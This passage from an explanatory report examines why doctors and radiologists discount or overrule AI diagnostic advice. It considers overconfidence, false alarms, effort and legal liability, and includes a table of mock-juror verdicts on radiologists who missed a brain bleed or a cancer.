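Overconfidence explains some of these results. It was the main problem among the fact-checkers, and endoscopists switched less often when they had been sure of their own diagnosis. If doctors overestimate themselves, they should resist the AI's advice most after committing to an answer, as they did in van der Zander's study. But clinicians who diagnosed ear diseases also answered first, and they accepted 79% of the AI's conflicting diagnoses. According to the main estimates, the chest X-ray radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight even though they did not give their own too much.

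The idea that experience of false alarms leads radiologists to discount AI advice fits the screening studies best. Radiologists accepted almost half of the German alerts but only 2.6% of the marks in Freer and Ulissey's study, which were right far less often. They seem to have sensibly adjusted to how often the software was right, but the programmes differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of false alarms. False alarms also can't explain why radiologists discounted an AI that was new to them and had a good published record, unless they carried over habits from older software.

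Doctors would be justified in discounting the AI's advice if they recognised that its evidence overlapped with their own. The chest X-ray results suggest that they don't, since in the best-fitting model radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent. A doctor who is unaware of the overlap can't be discounting because of it, but she may still benefit from discounting for another reason, as the doctor with the three-clue AI did.

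Lack of effort more plausibly explains why doctors fall short of the AI when they use chatbots than when they read images. Physicians using GPT-5.4 sent it few messages and left out many of its good suggestions, whereas the German radiologists took their time over alerts and still rejected half of them. In the chest X-ray experiment, a bonus moved radiologists' judgments closer to the AI's without making them more accurate, so more effort may lead doctors to use the advice more but not better.

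### What mock jurors think of overruling AI

Doctors also discounted advice in experiments where no patient could sue, so fear of liability can't be the whole explanation, though it could still change what they do in a clinic. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked American adults to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. The case descriptions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

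| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag seems to face more blame than one who had no AI. This gives radiologists a reason to accept even doubtful flags, so it can't explain why the London panels overruled so many correct ones. The risk of blame could lead to unnecessary tests if radiologists recalled women mainly to protect themselves.

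Agreement from the AI offered little protection, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. A radiologist therefore has a legal reason to be wary of an AI's "normal" result, because she may be blamed for a missed cancer even if the AI missed it too. This might be partly why the German readers sent thousands of examinations tagged "normal" to a consensus conference, although Eisemann and colleagues did not ask for their reasons.

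When participants learned how often the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share who sided with the patient in the missed brain bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. The drop was smaller in the missed cancer case and could have been due to chance. Participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury would. They also judged only missed disease, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a wrong AI recommendation and gave a harmful treatment.
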